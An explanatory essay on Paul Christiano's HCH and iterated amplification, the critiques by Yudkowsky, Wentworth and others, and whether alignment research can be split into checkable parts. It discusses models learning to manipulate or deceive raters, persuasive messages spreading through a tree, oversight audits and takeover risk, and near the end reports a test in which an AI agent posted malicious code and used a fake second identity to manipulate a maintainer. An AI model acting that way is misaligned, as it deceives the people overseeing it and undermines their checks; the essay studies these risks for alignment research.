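# Paul Christiano's HCH and iterated amplification, and whether alignment research can be split into checkable parts

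## How HCH and iterated amplification work, and what they assume

HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", is a thought experiment that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in January 2016. It concerns a problem in AI alignment, how to get trustworthy answers to questions too hard for any one person. A person who receives a question may hand smaller questions to copies of themselves, who may do the same, forming a tree. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposed method for training an AI model to behave roughly as such a tree would. Both rely on the decomposition assumption, which is that hard cognitive work can be divided into short subtasks whose answers combine into a good answer to the whole question. Researchers dispute this assumption, and the dispute matters for alignment research itself because AI agents now do some of that research and people have to check it.

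In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano defines an AI A as aligned with a person H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Developers often train towards this by having people demonstrate a task or rate a model's attempts, but this stops working once people can no longer tell a good attempt from a bad one. Developers then fall back on something measurable, such as the satisfaction users report. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warn that a model may learn to raise reported satisfaction by manipulating the users.

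### The definition of HCH

The post of 29 January 2016, which Christiano republished in 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH*, begins with a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question Q by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer Q if Hugh had access to the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult the machine too, and behind that machine stands another Hugh. Write H(Q, M) for the answer that a person gives to Q when they can put questions to M. Then HCH is a process that satisfies

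HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

The term appears on both sides of its own definition, as it does in its own acronym. (The idea of a recursive acronym came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the proposal's main critics.)

Readers of the republished post asked how such a process ends. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of Hughs, and nobody does any work. A commenter named Vaniver described a policy that does end, in which Hugh answers what he can and splits whatever is too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it with three lemmas, and ask a separate copy of himself to prove each one. The copy who receives the first lemma may ask for three smaller lemmas, and so on until some copy can write out a proof directly. Each copy then returns its answer to the copy that asked. Copies on different branches can't see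 each other's work, so they may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

Another commenter, cousin_it, noticed that the equation can have several solutions, some of them bad. For example, if an answer brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, a tree full of that answer satisfies the definition. Christiano agreed that when chains of questions might never end, the person alone does not determine what HCH is, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. A tree of fixed depth avoids the ambiguity, because the people at the bottom answer alone and the answers above follow from theirs.

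Ought, a research organisation that studied decomposition, worked with finite trees of this kind. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each worker has 15 minutes and the tree has a budget of n calls to workers; HCH is the limit as n goes to infinity. Replies have to arrive instantly, because otherwise the top worker's 15 minutes would limit the time available to everyone below. Ought also describes two extensions. Pointers let a worker pass on a label that stands for a long text without reading the text, or open the label to read it. Follow-up messages let a worker return to a copy that still remembers their earlier exchange, a version that Christiano calls strong HCH.

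No one can build a perfect imitation of a person, so Christiano defined three variants that someone could in principle build:

- HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ, for a reinforcement learning algorithm A (one that learns by trial and error to earn a high score), is A's output when it maximises the evaluation of a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
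- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a prediction market's forecast of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

In HCHᴾ, the algorithm P only ever predicts the reply of one person, whose help consists of P's other predictions. This differs from having P predict the output of HCH itself. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to give worse predictions but be easier to build.

In the best case, each variant would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market inside it, and would keep to the person's "enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a prudent and wise person would conclude with far more thought and help. No variant can be more capable than the system inside it. Christiano did not know whether they would be equally capable, but he guessed that max-HCHᴬ probably could be and the other two probably could not. He thought it just as unclear whether they would keep to the person's judgement. He also saw a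 tradeoff between capability and keeping to that judgement, because a guarded person makes the system weaker but more likely to serve that person's interests.

### The training loop

Iterated amplification builds towards the tree one layer at a time. In the version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018, H is a human expert and X is the model in training. Amplifyᴴ(X) is H and X working together to answer a question Q. H asks a copy of X a subquestion Q₁, reads its answer A₁, chooses the next subquestion, and writes a final answer A after k rounds, with k fixed in advance. Training then runs four processes in parallel.

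1. The system draws questions from a chosen range. H answers them with X's help, and the system stores each transcript: the question, the k subquestions with their answers, and H's final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's decisions, that is, which subquestion H would ask next and what H would conclude at the end.
3. H′ takes H's place. Working with X, it answers a much larger number of questions and produces pairs (Q, A).
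4. X learns from those pairs, by ordinary supervised learning, to give A directly when it receives Q.

The first three processes do the amplifying, and the last is distillation. H′ saves human labour. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so it should need far fewer examples from H than a model that had to learn whole tasks. H must keep providing examples after the first batch, because the subanswers change as X changes and H′ needs to learn how H responds to the new ones.

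At first X answers at random and is no help to H, but H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break a slightly harder question into easy pieces for X to answer, and X learns to answer the harder question directly. At each stage, H working with copies of X does modestly better than a single copy, and X is trained to match that performance. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, illustrates this with the defence of a computer network. One of the easiest tasks is to say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can do directly. A person can split one of the hardest tasks, "defend a collection of servers and routers", into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways in which the two might interact.

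The loop has no outside measure of success. A program that learns Go by playing itself can check who won, but here the standard for a good answer, including its value judgements, is implicit in how H combines the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Someone has to decide how to weigh speed against cost and what risks the city should accept, and X is supposed to learn these judgements along with the skill. If H weighs things badly, nothing in the loop will correct it.

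Iterated amplification has two further practical requirements. The training questions must cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, since otherwise H will ask X questions that X wasn't trained to answer. And when a question concerns a hundred-page design document, H must be able to split the question after looking at only small parts of the text, into subquestions that depend on less and less of the document until they concern isolated facts.

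The tree serves only to produce training data. Even during training, only one level of splitting takes place at a time, because X answers each subquestion directly instead of splitting it again, and the designers discard the decomposition when training ends. If all goes well, the finished model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H, but it may reach its answers in a completely different way, with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this important to the method's usefulness, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it whole. However, it weakens one reason for trusting the model, which is that people approved each step, because they approved the steps that produced the training data and never saw the reasoning that X uses.

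Christiano's wider plan therefore contains more than this loop. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which another writer wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes amplification followed by pure imitation as a common misconception of the plan. The amplified group also audits the new model by examining the reasons behind an action in depth at random moments and penalising any that look subversive. According to the FAQ, getting a model to describe its own reasoning in a form that people can follow is a major open problem.

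### How errors build up in a tree

Splitting a question into more parts creates more chances for error. Suppose someone splits a question in two, each recipient does the same, and this continues for six levels below the top. The tree then holds 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 answers. If each answer has an independent 99% chance of being right, and the result is right only if all of them are, the chance of a right result is 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%.

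Engineers use redundancy to deal with unreliable parts, and the same can be done here by having three copies try each question and taking the majority answer. If each try is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.9997 when p = 0.99. The chance that the majority is right at all 127 points is then about 96%. This requires 381 answers instead of 127, provided the three tries at each point share the same subanswers.

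The improvement depends on the copies making errors independently, and copies of one model may not. They share the same weights and training, so a question that misleads one may mislead all three. If half of the errors at each point are common to all three copies, the whole tree is right only about 52% of the time. If all of the errors are common, voting doesn't help, and the tree is right 28% of the time, as it was without voting. On a question that each copy answers correctly only 40% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy to 35%. Voting also requires answers that can match. Two good transit plans may have little in common, and for such cases Christiano suggested that the copies first discuss the question and then vote on one another's proposals.

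The 28% figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it is based on the assumption that nobody ever catches a mistake. A person who receives two contradictory subanswers can ask again. But the person who splits the question can also make mistakes, and Ought points out that a serious mistake at the top spoils the overall answer however good the work below it is. Distillation doesn't remove the problem either, since X learns from whatever the amplified group produced, including its mistakes.

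### Capability and alignment

The capability claim is that a large enough tree of people, each with little time, can answer the hard questions that matter. The alignment claim, which is easy to confuse with it, is that the tree, and a model trained on its answers, will still be trying to do what the person at the top wants.

A tree can be capable without being aligned. Ought notes that workers who can pass questions down and use pointers could run any computer program, with each worker carrying out a single step. In this limited sense the tree can compute anything a computer can, including the output of a program whose purpose none of the workers understands. Their good intentions would then not affect what the program does. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives a less exotic example, in which an operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue and one group of well-meaning agents proposes the subgoal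 of more views. Another group pursues that subgoal competently without knowing what it is for, and counts every view three times. The FAQ treats how to preserve alignment through amplification as an open question.

Christiano ties both claims to decomposition. Commenting on Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he agreed that aligned agents can jointly carry out an unaligned search for some result, and said that amplification works only if capability can grow without such a search. He thought this depends on how far cognitive work can be decomposed. His essay *Towards formalizing universality* gives a reason. Suppose a trained model relies on an effective rule of thumb that no team of people, however large, could understand. The team is then less capable than the model and unable to notice a plan that exploits the rule to deceive it. Christiano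 hopes that the tree would know at least as much as any simpler computation it has to oversee. If some effective kinds of reasoning are incomprehensible to any team of people, that hope fails and both claims are in doubt.

### Christiano's case for decomposition

For their capability claim, Christiano and colleagues need only that a person with several copies of X does better than one copy of X. A group of ten copies that does 10% better than a single copy is very inefficient, but its answers are still better than X's own, so X can learn from them. The next round then starts from the improved X. A human team that gained so little from ten members would not survive, so our experience of which work is worth delegating may make decomposition look harder than it needs to be for training.

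The transit example shows that the splitting can be ordinary. A single copy of X would have to make a snap judgement between the two designs. A person can instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what might go wrong with each. The question of cost can be split into construction, maintenance and non-financial drawbacks such as disruption, and an estimate of construction costs can start from comparable projects elsewhere. All of these questions are easier than the original. This need not be the best way to divide the problem, because a final copy of X that has read the subanswers should do better than one that hasn't.

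Christiano and colleagues then compare the amplified group with human organisations, which often far outperform individuals despite handicaps that the copies lack. Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, which is a serious obstacle for a firm with a deadline, but the copies can work one after another for as long as it takes. Organisations also lose effort to office politics and conflicting preferences, whereas training rewards each copy of X only for solving the problem at hand. On this view, sceptics have to explain why a group with these advantages would do no better than one of its members.

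Christiano and colleagues write that decomposing a task is strictly easier than solving it without X's help. Someone who can already solve the task alone can play H's part by ignoring the subanswers and writing down the solution, so H's part can be no harder than the task, and for many tasks it should be much easier. For example, a person can know which questions a transit plan raises without being able to answer them. Christiano and colleagues therefore argue that learning decompositions from people will often be much easier than learning complex behaviour from them directly.

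In his comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano accepted that amplification cannot beat letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not see this as a serious limitation, because he thought that people, including those who have only a short time each, "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face". Cousin_it pressed him to estimate what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions of the level below. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that with pointers it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", but he added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

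The low-bar argument is persuasive for any single round, but the method has to keep improving round after round, and the gains can shrink until progress levels off well short of the hardest questions. The comparison with organisations is weaker than it looks, since members of a real organisation spend years absorbing what their colleagues know, while a worker in the tree may have fifteen minutes and a single written question. H's part is no harder than the whole task, but that does not show anyone can do it when the task is, say, to find a new scientific idea and nobody yet knows which questions would lead there. Christiano holds the claim about eventual convergence with some confidence, but it is a judgement about human reasoning that he has not derived from anything firmer. Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work, and in their own tests a hand-written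 algorithm split up the tasks in place of a person.

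## Objections from Yudkowsky, Wentworth and others, with the replies

### Aligned parts in an unaligned whole

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique appeared with Christiano's replies inserted between its paragraphs. It begins with a point both men accept, that a system can be unaligned even if all of its parts are aligned. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. Searle concluded that such a system does not understand Chinese, but Yudkowsky thinks the whole room might, even though the man does not. If so, when the room orders a meal in Chinese, the man's own taste in food has no influence on the order.

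Yudkowsky sees a large tree of people in the same way. When he asked Christiano what such a tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and put one another in touch with other workers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If the tree understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions cannot govern what the tree does with it, because people can only refuse to help with a harmful plan if they recognise that it is harmful.

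Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The simplest methods use only the slope, which is how the error responds to a small change in each parameter. A method that also uses the second derivative, which is how the slope itself is changing, can take better steps, but for a million parameters that information fills a table of a trillion entries, called the Hessian. Hessian-free optimization uses calculus to find the table's effect in a few chosen directions with little computation, without ever writing the table down. Someone without calculus can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky picked this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let such a person use it in a design, let alone invent it.

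Suppose that each worker is clever but starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stops work for good. Yudkowsky asks how any number of such workers could invent calculus. He can see only the route that Ought noted, in which the workers carry out a program that none of them understands, in this case a general AI. So either the tree never gets to calculus, or it gets there in a way that means the argument for its alignment no longer applies.

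Christiano replied that his argument never relied on good parts making a good whole. In his view a system becomes unaligned through specific optimisation pressures, as when part of it searches for whatever scores well on some measure and finds something harmful. He wants to start with weak agents that don't search this way, combine them into more capable systems that don't either, and then repeat the process. Yudkowsky had described how this could fail if the workers kept whichever outputs they most approved of, since a powerful enough search for approval would find outputs that deceive them. Christiano conceded this. He traced the remaining dispute to "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then test them. He said Hessian-free optimization itself would not work as a test because inventing algorithms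 was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

This answers the charge of a fallacy but not the test case, because Christiano still has to show that the tree can work out calculus by steps that somebody in it understands. A later commenter pointed out that the helpers in iterated amplification do not remain novices, so the person at the top eventually consults models that can already do calculus. That makes it more plausible that the system would be capable, but gives less reason to think it would be aligned, since the person at the top may still understand only a little of what those models are doing.

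Yudkowsky also doubted that repetition by itself adds ability. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification, but AlphaGo can use the rules of Go to determine which games it has won. Yudkowsky imagined a Go network whose moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer. In his example, engineers train a second network to immediately produce the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, then run the second for another 200 steps. If the original network's judgement stops improving at some point, the procedure cannot get past that point, because no outside score corrects that judgement. This objection concerns only capability, and Christiano accepted the limit it implies, trusting that people eventually reach good enough answers.

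### Imitation, perfect and imperfect

Yudkowsky did admire one part of the proposal, the idea of exactly imitating a person. Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Ordinary training rewards the property that developers can measure, which leaves room for other behaviour they haven't detected. An exact imitation of a person avoids this problem because its outputs have whatever properties the person's would have. Yudkowsky was willing to call some people, including Christiano, reasonably aligned, and he thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things.

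He objects that exact imitation may be harder than superhuman ability. It is harder to build a program that plays Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that no scholar could tell the difference than to build one that beats him. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that could imitate a person exactly would need that person's abilities in addition to its own. Developers would therefore have to build a very powerful AI, and have some reason to trust it, before they could use the safe method.

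If developers accept a looser imitation, its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would trust a copy that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower. He would not trust a copy just because people could not tell it from a person, since it might differ in ways they fail to notice. This objection concerns the alignment of any model that developers could actually train. It does not apply to HCH as defined, which assumes perfect copies.

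Christiano granted most of this. He thought perfect imitation implausible and had never counted on it to keep out hidden extras. His plan relies instead on an audit by the amplified group, and on a way to find the situations in which a model is most likely to behave badly or to understand the model well enough to rule such behaviour out. The group could examine the model's workings through, for example, a second model that shares its weights and explains its actions. A model trained this way could make many mistakes, as long as they came from incompetence and not from a search for something harmful. Christiano considered both problems hard, and said that proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him his approach was doomed.

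Christiano had addressed how to begin in an earlier exchange. He argued that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it to oversee the next. The overseer is then never far behind the model in training, and alignment only has to survive a series of small steps. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would answer that any learner able to help with serious thinking would already be powerful enough to develop aims of its own. Christiano replied that the first step needs only an AI like those that already existed, and that critics should say what such systems could not do. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, in which a series of ever better players learned to imitate one another. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that repeated imitation can raise ability, but weak evidence about alignment, because the rules of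 Go corrected it throughout.

Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors and using samples of real human behaviour to eliminate the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take about 14 million samples per bad predictor, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano thought a small fixed number per predictor would be enough, but by then he had lost confidence in the scheme for other reasons. He agreed that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a method useless against less careful competitors.

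Yudkowsky concluded that the approach could not produce a powerful aligned AI for anyone who did not already have one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and said that most of them would affect any other approach based on machine learning. He may be right about that, but defenders of iterated amplification can no longer argue that a system is trustworthy just because its training data came from humans. Their argument now depends on oversight tools that nobody had built as of 2018.

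### HCH as a bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a 2022 post. He calls HCH the Infinite Bureaucracy and expects it to fail in the same ways as real bureaucracies. A defender might reply that everyone in HCH is trying to help, but Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too. He called the post a rant and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

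Wentworth's argument here concerns how capable the HCH tree would be. He thinks organisations fail because coordination is scarce, and so are good interfaces, meaning ways of dividing a problem so that people can work on the pieces without knowing much about one another's work. Production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods have good interfaces, but people rarely find new ones, even though anyone who could do so reliably would make a fortune. Managers also can't write instructions that cover every situation, so the people below them have to fill the gaps with guesses. In Wentworth's example, a business owner knows what they want from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but he would expect an owner who was also a legal expert to write a better contract than the two of them together. He expects this gap even though both people are honest and there has long been money to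 be made by closing it. He also cites a relay experiment by Ought in which people made poor progress on programming puzzles.

Wei Dai thought that Wentworth had applied intuitions about human institutions to HCH without showing that they still held. For example, people are expensive, so organisations have to economise on coordinators, whereas an HCH tree can add more copies at little cost. Wentworth gave this some weight, but he would expect organisations to spend a large part of their budgets on extra coordinators if that solved the problem, and most do not.

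Dai put more emphasis on conflicting interests. Economists' models of why firms exist, and of where markets waste resources, assume that the participants want different things. Without that assumption, most of the waste disappears from the models and it becomes hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. Copies of one person should want the same things. Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same literature. He thought that much of the difficulty lies in credit assignment, or working out which parts of a joint effort led to the result, which is hard even when nobody is trying to claim the credit. Prices help with this because they carry information about what is scarce. A third commenter gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk. The negotiations shrank dramatically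 after they let everyone do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid.

Dai accepted that prices carry information, but added that people with conflicting interests also distort them. He asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour would still not be enough. Wentworth pointed to the startups where he had worked. Most had about 20 people, who broadly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. That is reasonable evidence that shared aims are not enough, but it doesn't settle Dai's question, since no startup has unlimited labour. Dai doubted HCH too, partly for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth was too sure of himself.

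Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He argued that if every member of the group is the same model, designers can develop an elaborate method of collaboration for the copies once and reuse it everywhere, while a firm has to teach its methods to each employee. Wentworth agreed, but said that if so much depended on this, proposals should make it central and researchers should be testing it on people.

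Shah and Wentworth disagreed about whether the group's size would help. After 100 rounds in which each agent can ask two subquestions, the method approximates a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Shah thought a group that large would have strategies that no human organisation has. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that the pattern reverses at some enormous size. Shah conceded that size helps only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one. He believes it does, partly because real small teams tend to do better than individuals.

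Shah also argued that typical bureaucrats do not share their organisation's goals, whereas the copies would. When Wentworth asked why a model that imitates people would be any different, Shah said he meant a model trained to do a task at roughly human level, without people's other desires. He considers producing such a model the hard part, and a separate question. His optimism about what the group can do therefore assumes that someone has already solved much of the alignment problem for its members.

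Rohin Shah and John Wentworth each imagined a group of copies of himself. Shah thought his copies would do far better together than one of them alone, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought his group would do fine, mainly because it wouldn't use very many copies. He expected them to refuse to work in a hierarchy and to form small teams connected by forums and bounties.

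### Persuasive messages

Wentworth's other argument applies even if every worker means well. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question they received and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a compelling argument attached. Each reader may pass this message up. How far it gets depends on how persuasive it is, and even a false message can be persuasive. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and the one that reaches the top may be the most persuasive of an astronomical number.

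A simple calculation shows how much depends on the readers. Let each person ask ten subquestions, let one answer in a thousand at the bottom carry a message of this kind, and let each reader pass on any such message with probability q. If the proportion of affected answers at one level is p, then at the next level up it is

1 − (1 − qp)¹⁰,

which is close to 10qp while p is small. With q = 5%, the proportion halves at each level, and after ten levels it is about one in a million. With q = 20%, it roughly doubles at first, and after ten levels the answer at the top is affected about half the time. The dividing line is q = 1/10, one divided by the number of subquestions. It would not be enough for readers to be careful on average, because the messages that survive are the ones for which q is highest.

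This objection concerns both capability, because the tree returns wrong answers, and alignment, because the tree ends up promoting something nobody in it set out to promote. Shah agreed that this could be a major problem, but he knew of no good evidence from real organisations that it is bad enough to make teams worthless. Wentworth thought that copies of himself would watch for such messages, but he distrusted his own confidence, because most people probably believe that a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong. He also noted that people tend to reflexively omit evidence against their own answers, which helps claims spread. He would be considerably more optimistic if the workers could run experiments, because an experiment can show that a persuasive argument is wrong.

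Another critic found a similar pressure in the training loop. Suppose H, the human expert, has several copies of the model work on a plan and stops them as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to reach plans H likes as quickly as possible. The critic suggested that after a few more rounds the models might be extremely good at manipulating H, who would be relying on them to summarise the evidence and predict the results.

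Dai replied that this left out corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's approach. A corrigible model tries to help its user and keep the user in control, and it does not need a complete and correct account of human values to do so. As Dai understood it, Christiano hoped that models could learn corrigibility more easily than values, and that small errors in it would do less damage. A model with slightly wrong values has a motive to manipulate H into accepting them, which a slightly imperfect helper may lack. Dai warned that this advantage might be illusory, and added that H also has to behave corrigibly, so the scheme would fail with a religious fanatic in the role. Corrigibility would remove a motive for manipulation, but training could still favour whatever H happens to approve.

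### How much each worker has to know

A commenter on Wentworth's post who had worked on many engineering design teams argued that dividing the work more finely can ruin it. Ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could alone, by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the task largely overlap. They have to because abstractions leak. A simplified description of a component fails in some situations, and whoever relies on it then needs to know how the component actually works. The commenter had often worked on a project's algorithms while also checking the specifications of its lasers and chips, without being the best person for any of these jobs. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away when someone realised that the customer needed something slightly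 different. The commenter expected the project to collapse if a manager replaced the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

This objection is about capability, specifically how much one mind has to hold at once. It is more specific than the complaint about bureaucracy because neither shared aims nor free labour addresses it. Adding copies does not increase how much each mind can hold, and a limit of fifteen minutes or a day keeps that amount low. Distillation might increase it, since a trained model can hold in its weights what many workers found out separately, but the amplified group first has to produce good answers for the model to learn from.

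Another commenter objected that large groups do succeed, and that nearly all startups from the Y Combinator programme that sold or went public for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth thought that success leads to hiring more often than hiring leads to success, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that a group of 100 can match any individual by letting one member do the whole job, so the success of large groups proves little. HCH needs a group to succeed when no member does more than a small part, and Wentworth thinks an alignment plan could fail on a single subproblem that people cannot divide.

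In a separate discussion of factored cognition, a commenter compared understanding to a meeting. A participant may sit in silence for an hour, and speak only when a colleague proposes an idea that the participant tried last week and knows doesn't work. A worker in the tree submits a report and leaves, so they are absent when their knowledge becomes relevant. Strong HCH partly addresses this by allowing follow-up messages, so a reader can go back and ask the worker. But the reader has to suspect that there is something to ask about, and in the meeting only the person who had tried the idea knew that.

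## Whether alignment research splits into parts that people can check

Christiano offered HCH as a model of a person's considered judgement, and iterated amplification as a way to train an AI system. Neither was a plan for organising research, although the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues names "advancing the scientific frontier" among its target tasks. If AI agents come to produce most alignment research, people will still have to decide whether to believe it, so the assumption that work can be decomposed has to hold for checking the research as well as for doing it.

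### One problem that nobody can divide

Wentworth's point that one indivisible subproblem could defeat an alignment plan applies to any plan that relies mainly on decomposition. For such a plan to work, people have to be able to split alignment into subproblems, and split those again, without missing anything crucial at any step. This is hard if there are many subproblems. If there are 50, and each independently has a 98% chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is about 36%.

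But someone may still be able to solve a problem that nobody can divide. A worker with fifteen minutes can't, but a research programme can give the whole problem to one person for a year, or to a close team like the engineers who kept explaining their work to one another. An indivisible problem stops the research only if it is also too big for them. Developers could then give it to an AI agent that can keep track of more at once than any person can, but they would need some way to tell whether the agent's solution was right.

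Wentworth's argument also assumes that researchers cannot avoid the exception. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano complains that Yudkowsky objects to particular versions of a research project without allowing for future researchers' freedom to choose a better one. He adds that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning there may be several and only one has to work out. Wentworth could still be right that every approach involves some indivisible problem, but he doesn't identify one in his argument.

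### The dispute over checking

Christiano was responding to *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Several of them concern checking. Yudkowsky thinks survival requires a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AI. People don't know how to do this safely today, so an AI that finds a way must know something they don't, and they can't work out everything its plan would do from their own knowledge. He thinks that if they could foresee all the effects of the AI's plans, it would be too weak to help.

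Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics they hadn't discovered. He adds that human raters make predictable errors, which an AI will learn if it trains on their ratings. He also argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive the raters.

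Christiano took this claim to cover an AI's contributions to alignment research, and called it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. He expected AI systems to help with alignment by suggesting ideas, spotting problems and proposing changes well before they became catastrophically dangerous. He also expected early powerful systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects. This is a looser form of the decomposition assumption, without a fixed tree or a time limit for each worker.

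Yudkowsky's air conditioner example supports his argument less than he suggests, because people in the thirteenth century could have switched the machine on and felt the cold air. Engineers often check a design by trying it out, but doing that with a powerful AI is dangerous. Christiano agreed with much of this. He wrote that people usually settle hard technical questions by seeing what fails, but that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thought people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, though he still expected experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers a lot. His point that checking work is easier than producing it in virtually every field is therefore good evidence that people can check the experimental parts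 of alignment research, but much weaker evidence that they can check the final judgement that a system is safe.

Wentworth later challenged the general claim that checking work is easier than doing it. His example was that writing a program that halts is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. Christiano replied that if someone gave him a program and he couldn't tell whether it halts, he would send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Wentworth thought the difficulty would return if the program's writer was trying to fool the checker. He said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem.

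Christiano's answer was to divide the checking, so that one AI could search another's work for flaws and people would only have to judge the ones it reported. This could help because it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw anywhere in it, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has a particular flaw. He had looked at some results from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could see the tricks fairly easily once they were explained. He asked for examples of flaws that people struggle to recognise even after someone points them out. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He cited jury trials, which he considers wildly unreliable, as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow one lawyer's correct criticism of another.

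Software is a favourable case for Christiano because, as he pointed out, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the program. A critic who claims that an experiment on a small model reveals little about a much larger one has no such demonstration, so a person still has to decide how much the objection matters.

Christiano's public statements have since become more urgent. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover in the next three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. One of his examples came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's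 Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's maintainer, who was checking the code, got in its way, the agent tried to manipulate them by creating a second identity, posing as a user, to persuade them that the change was reasonable.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, and higher if developers moved ahead at full speed. Asked about AI companies' work on better algorithms, he said "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Patel summarises Christiano's view as being that no single current technical approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they improve. None of this withdraws the 2022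 claim about checking, but it makes the claim more important, because somebody has to be able to recognise a solution if AI systems are to find it.

### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up this problem in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He separates empirical alignment research, which people can test by experiment, from conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods such as mathematical proof help much. The distinction depends on how people can evaluate the work. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it would not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad, but that the rest is closer to philosophy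 or forecasting the distant future, where their record is worse. How a model would behave once it could seize power is a conceptual question in this sense, since nobody can safely run the experiment.

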